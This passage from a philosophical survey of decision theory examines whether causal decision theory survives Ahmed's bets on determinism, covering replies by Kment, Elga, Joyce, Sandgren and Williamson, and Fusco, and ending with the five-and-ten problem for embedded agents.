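This gives the right answer to both bets. $L$ keeps its truth value whatever she says, so affirming it is worth 0.95 and denying it is worth 0.05. In the bet on the past, if she raised her arm, the world yesterday would have been in a state that led to her raising it, so $N$ would be false and she would lose 1. If she kept it down, $N$ would be true and she would win 1.

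Kment responds with a third bet. It has the same payoffs as the bet on the past, but depends on a slightly different proposition:

- $N$ says that the state of the universe yesterday, whatever it was, together with the *actual* laws, necessitates that she doesn't raise her arm.
- $N'$ says that the laws, whatever they are, together with the *actual* state of the universe yesterday, necessitate this.

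If the past would have been different had she acted differently, but the laws would not, then $N'$ has the same truth value whichever act she considers, because it refers to yesterday's actual state. CDT therefore gives $N'$ the same weight in both rows and again favours raising her arm, by a margin of 9. She can still be certain that she will lose 1 if she raises it and win 1 if she doesn't.

So a causalist who keeps the past fixed gets the original two bets wrong, and one who keeps the laws fixed gets Kment's bet wrong. Keeping the laws fixed also causes trouble in Newcomb's problem. If the prediction follows from the past and the laws, the past might have differed in a way that changed the prediction if the agent had chosen differently, so the case for taking both boxes is no longer secure.

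### Elga's dilemma

Elga (2021), in *Confession of a causal decision theorist*, proves that no account of supposing can satisfy a causalist completely. The proof covers every theory that evaluates an act by its expected value on the supposition that the agent performs it. These theories include EDT and the versions of CDT due to Stalnaker, Gibbard and Harper, Lewis, Skyrms and Joyce.

Elga uses two problems in which the agent has the same credences and the same acts. In one, she bets on $L$ as before, affirming it by raising her hand and denying it by keeping her hand down. The other is a kind of Newcomb's problem. Let $H$ be the proposition that the state of the world at the start of 1900, combined with $L$, entails that she raises her hand. She gets a large benefit $M$ if $H$ is true and a small benefit $T$ if she keeps her hand down:

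| | $H$ is true | $H$ is false |
|---|---|---|
| Raise hand | $M$ | 0 |
| Keep hand down | $M + T$ | $T$ |

She can't influence what the world was like in 1900, and keeping her hand down dominates. A causalist therefore wants her to keep it down here, but to raise it in the bet on $L$.

If $L$ is true, she raises her hand exactly when $H$ is true. Two of the combinations below are therefore impossible and have probability 0. The letters stand for her other suppositional credences, whatever they may be:

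| | $H$ and $L$ | $H$ but not $L$ | $L$ but not $H$ | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supposing she raises it | $a$ | $b$ | 0 | $c$ |
| Supposing she doesn't | 0 | $d$ | $e$ | $f$ |

For raising her hand to be better in the bet on $L$, affirming $L$ must be more likely to be true than denying it:

$$a > d + f$$

For keeping it down to be better in the other problem, we need

$$M(a + b) < Md + T$$

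for all positive $M$ and $T$. If $a + b$ were greater than $d$, a large enough $M$ would reverse the inequality, so $a + b \le d$. But then $a \le d$, which contradicts $a > d + f$.

Causalists want to hold fixed everything outside the agent's influence, but here they cannot. Suppose the agent's credence in $L$ stays at 0.95 whichever act she supposes. If she supposes that she raises her hand, $L$ implies $H$, so $H$ must have a probability of at least 0.95. If she supposes that she doesn't, $L$ implies that $H$ is false, so $H$ has a probability of at most 0.05. So if her credence in the laws stays fixed, her credence about 1900 must change with the act she supposes.

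A causalist has to give up at least one of these commitments, and Elga describes the options without choosing between them. The causalist could say that an agent should not always bet on the laws she believes in, perhaps because her choices have some influence over what the laws are. The causalist could instead give up dominance in the problem about 1900, on the ground that few people care about such things. A third option is to abandon the idea that each theory needs a single way of supposing an act. The agent might hold the laws fixed when betting on the laws, and the past fixed when her payoff depends on the past. But the causalist would then have to explain how the decision determines what she holds fixed, especially when it combines both kinds of payoff.

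### Whether there is a decision to make

Schwarz points out in *Fixing the Past and the Laws (EDC, ch.5)* that Ahmed's bets assume it still makes sense to ask what someone should do in a deterministic world. Joyce limits this assumption in a 2016 review of Ahmed's book. He argues that if an agent could not have done otherwise, she could not have done better, so there is nothing to say about what she should do. An agent whose states each allow only one act is, in his words, engaged in "an epistemic exercise, not an agential one".

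Joyce's reply applies only when the agent's payoffs force her to use states that settle her act. Joyce isn't claiming that determinism abolishes choice. Someone deciding whether to take an umbrella, for example, can use the states "rain" and "no rain", which leave both acts open.

Sandgren and Williamson (2020), in *Determinism, Counterfactuals, and Decision*, find this hard to accept. If someone can treat both acts as open when she cares only about rain, it's unclear why caring about what the laws determine should prevent her from doing so. They also construct a case to which the reply does not apply:

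| | State 1 (rules out $A$) | State 2 (rules out $B$) | State 3 (rules out $C$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $A$ | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| $B$ | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| $C$ | 10 | 10 | 0 |

Each state leaves two acts open, so the agent has a real choice whichever state she is in. If she thinks the states equally likely, CDT values $A$ at 33.3 and the other two acts at 6.7 each. But $A$ pays 100 only in the state where she cannot choose it, so anyone who chooses $A$ is certain to get nothing. Calling the problem a non-decision doesn't help her, and neither does telling her that she can choose between two acts, because she doesn't know which two.

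In some of Ahmed's cases, the agent is confident but not certain that determinism is true. Joyce holds that she should consider only the possibility that it is false, because only in that case does she have a choice. Kment objects with a bet on determinism. Betting on it pays a million dollars if it is true and nothing if it is false. Betting against it loses a million dollars if it is true and wins one dollar if it is false. If the agent is 99 per cent confident of determinism, betting on it has an expected value of $990,000 and betting against it about −$990,000. By Joyce's reasoning, the agent should ignore the possibility that determinism is true and bet against it to win the dollar.

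Joyce might say this bet falls outside his theory, but he would then need to explain why. The agent is sure the bets will pay out, and a causalist who cannot advise her to take the million leaves an ordinary question about money unanswered.

### Discarding outcomes that would break the laws

Sandgren and Williamson accept that these are decisions and change CDT to handle them. In their example, Simone is certain that determinism is true. She is also 99 per cent confident in a claim about the past which, given the laws, rules out her taking a particular bet. If she takes the bet, she wins a car worth $10,000 if the claim is true and loses $10 if it is false. CDT values the bet at almost $9,900, although she could win it only by breaking a law of nature.

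They agree that Simone *would* win if the fact held and she took the bet, but they think this is irrelevant to her choice because she knows that she can't bring it about lawfully. In their *Selective Causal Decision Theory*, the agent first discards every combination of an act and a dependency hypothesis that she knows would break the laws. For each act, she then scales up her credences in the remaining hypotheses so that they add up to 1. Finally, she calculates expected utility as Lewis does.

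Losing is the only outcome left for Simone, so the bet is worth −10. The same steps give values of −1 and 1 in the bet on the past, and 0, 10 and 10 for $A$, $B$ and $C$. In Newcomb's problem with a 99 per cent reliable predictor, no combination would break the laws, so the rule still recommends taking both boxes. Sandgren and Williamson insist that the rule is causal because it discards an outcome when pursuing it would be futile, whatever evidence the act provides.

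Sandgren and Williamson consider three answers to how sure the agent must be that an outcome would break the laws, without settling on one. If she must be certain, an agent who is only 99 per cent sure should raise her arm in a bet like Ahmed's. If high confidence is enough, the theory needs a threshold, and a tiny drop in confidence could reverse its recommendation. If she must *know* that the outcome would break the laws, her best choice depends on what counts as knowledge.

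Kment raises a deeper objection, using a case in which the agent is again certain of determinism. Yesterday somebody tossed a coin that had a 0.6 chance of landing tails, and the agent doesn't know the result. If she raises her arm, she wins 1 when $N$ is true or the coin landed heads. If she doesn't, she wins 1 when $N$ is true and the coin landed tails.

Raising her arm means that $N$ is false, so she wins only with heads, which has probability 0.4. Not raising it means that $N$ is true, so she wins with tails, which has probability 0.6. She should therefore keep her arm down. Now suppose her credence in $N$ is ½ and she follows Sandgren and Williamson's steps. There are three hypotheses about how her winnings depend on her act:

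| | $N$ and tails (0.3) | Not $N$, and tails (0.3) | Heads (0.4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise arm | impossible | 0 | 1 |
| Don't raise arm | 1 | impossible | 0 |

After discarding the impossible cells, she values raising her arm at 0.4/0.7 ≈ 0.57 and not raising it at 0.3/0.7 ≈ 0.43. The rule therefore recommends raising it, which is the worse bet.

The mistake comes from the heads column. Half of it consists of possibilities in which $N$ is true, and these also rule out raising her arm. If she split the column by whether $N$ is true, she would discard that half and get the correct figures of 0.4 and 0.6. But Sandgren and Williamson make states only as detailed as needed to show how outcomes depend on acts. Her winnings depend on her act in the same way throughout the heads column, so they don't split it. They could allow finer states, but would then need a new account of which states to use.

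### A mixture of evidential and causal decision theory

Kment has a different view of what a causalist should hold fixed. An agent's decision has no causal effect on some facts, including the laws and, unless causation can run backwards, the past. On Kment's view, the agent should take these facts as given and ask which act would be best. The value of an act is then the value of its outcome in the *possible* worlds where she performs it and all the unaffected facts are as they actually are.

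If the unaffected facts rule out an act, no such worlds exist and the act has no value of this kind. Kment therefore has her estimate each act's value on the assumption that the unaffected facts are compatible with it. Write $\Diamond A$ for that assumption, and $\mathrm{Det}_A$ for the proposition that the unaffected facts settle whether she does $A$. Kment shows that the value of $A$ is then

$$\mathrm{Cr}(\mathrm{Det}_A \mid \Diamond A)\,EU_e(A \mid \mathrm{Det}_A) + \mathrm{Cr}(\neg\mathrm{Det}_A \mid \Diamond A)\,EU_c(A \mid \neg\mathrm{Det}_A)$$

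The agent uses EDT on the assumption that the unaffected facts determine whether she does $A$, and CDT on the assumption that they don't. She uses EDT in the first case because facts that determine whether she does $A$ are compatible with $A$ exactly when she does $A$, so assuming that they are compatible with $A$ is the same as assuming that she does it.

The rule gives the right answer to both arm-raising bets and to the bet with the coin. In the bet on $L$, suppose the laws leave both acts open if $L$ is false. If we assume that she could affirm $L$, we eliminate the middle row of the earlier table, so affirming is worth 0.475/0.525 ≈ 0.90. If we assume that she could deny $L$, we eliminate the top row, so denying is worth 0.05/0.525 ≈ 0.10.

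But the rule does not always tell her to bet on the laws she believes in. In another of Kment's examples, there are three possibilities:

| Possibility | Credence |
|---|---|
| $L$ is true and determines that she denies it | 0.6 |
| $L$ is true and determines that she affirms it | 0.1 |
| $L$ is false and the laws leave both acts open | 0.3 |

She is 70 per cent confident of $L$. If affirming $L$ is compatible with the unaffected facts, only the possibilities with credences 0.1 and 0.3 remain, so affirming is worth 0.1/0.4 = ¼. If denying $L$ is compatible with them, only the possibilities with credences 0.6 and 0.3 remain, so denying is worth 0.3/0.9 = ⅓, and she should deny $L$.

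This conflicts with Ahmed's principle that someone choosing between bets with the same payoffs, on propositions she can't influence, should bet on the more probable one. Kment replies that the principle is false. Suppose that raising her arm is a bet on $N$, keeping it down is a bet against $N$, and she thinks $N$ more likely than not. Under the principle, she should raise her arm, even though she is then guaranteed to lose. That is a good reason to reject the principle as it stands, but it doesn't make denying $L$ much easier to accept. Kment stipulates that her choice is probabilistically independent of $L$, so affirming $L$ is worth 0.7 on EDT.

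Kment's rule also changes the advice about Newcomb's problem. Suppose that the predictor is 99 per cent reliable, and that the agent thinks she is equally likely to take one box or both. If she is certain that the unaffected facts determine her choice, the rule agrees with EDT and favours one box by 979,000. If she is certain that they don't, it agrees with CDT and favours both by 1,000. To see what happens in between, let $w$ be the weight on the evidential part, which is the same for both acts here. Taking one box is better when

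$$979{,}000\,w > 1{,}000\,(1 - w)$$

that is, when $w$ is above about 0.001. If she is as likely to choose one box as both whether or not the facts determine her choice, this corresponds to a credence of about 0.002 that they do. So someone who gives determinism even a 1 per cent chance should take one box. Kment presents the theory as a compromise between CDT and EDT, but with these payoffs it will side with EDT for almost anyone who takes determinism seriously.

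The theory is therefore incompatible with the ordinary dominance principle, which always recommends taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem. Kment replaces it with *restricted dominance*. The states must still be counterfactually independent of both acts, but each state's unconditional probability must also stay the same when the agent assumes $\Diamond A$ and when she assumes $\Diamond B$. In the bet on the past, $N$ has probability 0 if raising her arm is compatible with the unaffected facts and 1 if keeping it down is compatible with them, so the principle doesn't apply. In Newcomb's problem, the principle applies if the agent is certain that nothing determines her choice.

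Kment considers an objection about near-determinism. Suppose the unaffected facts give one of the agent's acts a chance of 0.99, then 0.999, and so on. As long as they don't determine the act, taking both boxes remains better by 1,000. If they do determine it, taking one box is better by 979,000. Kment replies that this jump is unsurprising. When both acts have some chance, both are compatible with the facts, and assuming that they are gives her no information about the box. When the facts determine her act, assuming that they are compatible with one-boxing gives her a great deal of information about it.

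This explains where the jump comes from, but it will satisfy only someone who already accepts that an agent should assume that her act is compatible with the facts it does not affect. Someone who doubts this can treat the jump as a reason to reject the assumption.

### Beliefs that change during deliberation

Fusco tries to defend CDT by questioning how Elga uses the agent's credences. The agent starts both of Elga's problems with the same credences, but she learns what she can win before she acts. This can change how confident she is of each act, and so what she thinks the past and the laws predict. Her credences may therefore differ between the two problems by the time she acts. If so, Elga's proof shows only that no *single* set of credences supports both choices.

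Fusco illustrates this with an agent who lives in Hoboken and can take a free bus to Secaucus. A very reliable predictor has left $10 in Hoboken if he expected the agent to stay, or $15 in Secaucus if he expected her to go. If the agent's credence that she will go is $s$, then under CDT the expected value of going is about $15s$ and that of staying is about $10(1 - s)$. When $s = 0.25$, staying is better, because it is worth 7.5 and going is worth 3.75. But if she becomes confident that she will go, going is better.

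In Skyrms's theory, the agent repeatedly shifts her credence towards whichever act currently looks better. Starting from 0.25, she would end up staying. Fusco's theory is more permissive. It allows any act that would still look at least as good as the alternatives once the agent was almost certain she would do it, and both staying and going pass this test. Fusco argues that in Elga's problems the agent can become confident that she will raise her hand when she bets on $L$, and that she will keep it down when her payoff depends on 1900.

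Someone might object that she could face both problems at once. Fusco replies that this would be a different problem, with the payoffs added together. Keeping her hand down would then dominate only if $T$ is larger than the stake on $L$, so CDT has no prior commitment to keeping it down.

That answers the objection, but changing credences are not enough to produce the choices Elga's causalist wants. With small miracles, denying $L$ was 0.05 better than affirming it, however confident the agent was that she would affirm it. If the laws stay fixed, $H$ has a probability of at least 0.95 on the supposition that she raises her hand, and at most 0.05 on the supposition that she doesn't. So she should raise her hand in the problem about 1900 when $M$ is large, however confident she is that she will keep it down. Fusco declines to say whether the past or the laws would have been different, and argues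 that the agent can decide without knowing. But in Elga's problems, the choice seems to depend on which would have been different.

Fusco's test also does not change CDT's advice about the bet on the past. If the agent holds $N$ fixed, raising her arm is better by 9 at every credence, even when she is almost certain that she will raise it and lose. Fusco can accept this as another case like Newcomb's problem, but then Ahmed's original objection stands.

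### An agent who knows what she will do

In all these bets, the agent knows that something determines her act but not which act it will be. A further problem arises if she is certain which act she will perform. Suppose that a five-dollar bill and a ten-dollar bill are on a table, she may take one, and she is certain that she will take the five. To calculate the value of taking the ten, EDT would have to divide by her credence that she will take it, which is 0, so the conditional probability is undefined. As Fusco notes, some definitions of conditional probability cover acts with probability 0. But her ordinary credences don't determine these probabilities, so she would need some other basis for thinking that taking the ten gets her ten dollars.

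She might try replacing the conditional probability with a plain "if … then". In logic, the *material conditional* "if she takes the ten, she gets nothing" means only that either she doesn't take the ten or she gets nothing. Since she doesn't take the ten, this is true, and so is "if she takes the ten, she gets a million dollars". She can't use these conditionals to choose, because every one that starts from an act she won't perform is trivially true.

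Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant discuss this as the *five-and-ten problem* in their work on embedded agency, which studies agents that are part of the world they reason about. Their agent is a computer program that can prove theorems about its own code. It looks for a proof that "if the program takes the five, it gets $x$, and if it takes the ten, it gets $y$," for some values of $x$ and $y$. If it finds one in which $x$ is greater than $y$, it takes the five, and otherwise it takes the ten.

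Let $S$ be the statement "if the program takes the five, it gets 5, and if it takes the ten, it gets 0." Suppose there is a proof of $S$ and the program finds it. It then takes the five and gets 5, so the first half of $S$ is true. It doesn't take the ten, so the second half is trivially true. This shows that if $S$ is provable, then $S$ is true. The program's logical system can prove this too, and according to *Löb's theorem*, a system that can prove "if $S$ is provable, then $S$ is true" can also prove $S$. So a proof of $S$ exists, and if the program searches long enough, it finds the proof and takes the five.

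Everything the program has proved is true, but it wrongly treats a material conditional as a description of what would happen if it took the ten. It also didn't start out certain that it would take the five, so telling it not to predict its own choice while deliberating, as Spohn and Levi might, would not be enough. It would have to stop using such proofs to compare its acts.

The five-and-ten problem also causes difficulties for the replies to Ahmed. Suppose a person is certain that the past and the laws determine that she takes the five. Under Kment's rule, she must value taking the ten on the assumption that this act is compatible with the unaffected facts. She gives that assumption a credence of 0, so the value is undefined. Sandgren and Williamson allow an act only if at least one hypothesis remains after the agent discards those under which the act would break the laws. No hypothesis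 remains for taking the ten, so they would have her take the five.

Ordinary CDT with small miracles gives the sensible answer. If she took the ten, she would have ten dollars, and a tiny violation of the laws in her brain would not affect the bill's value. CDT reaches this answer by evaluating the act in a world that she is certain is not actual. It recommends raising her arm in Ahmed's bet for the same reason.
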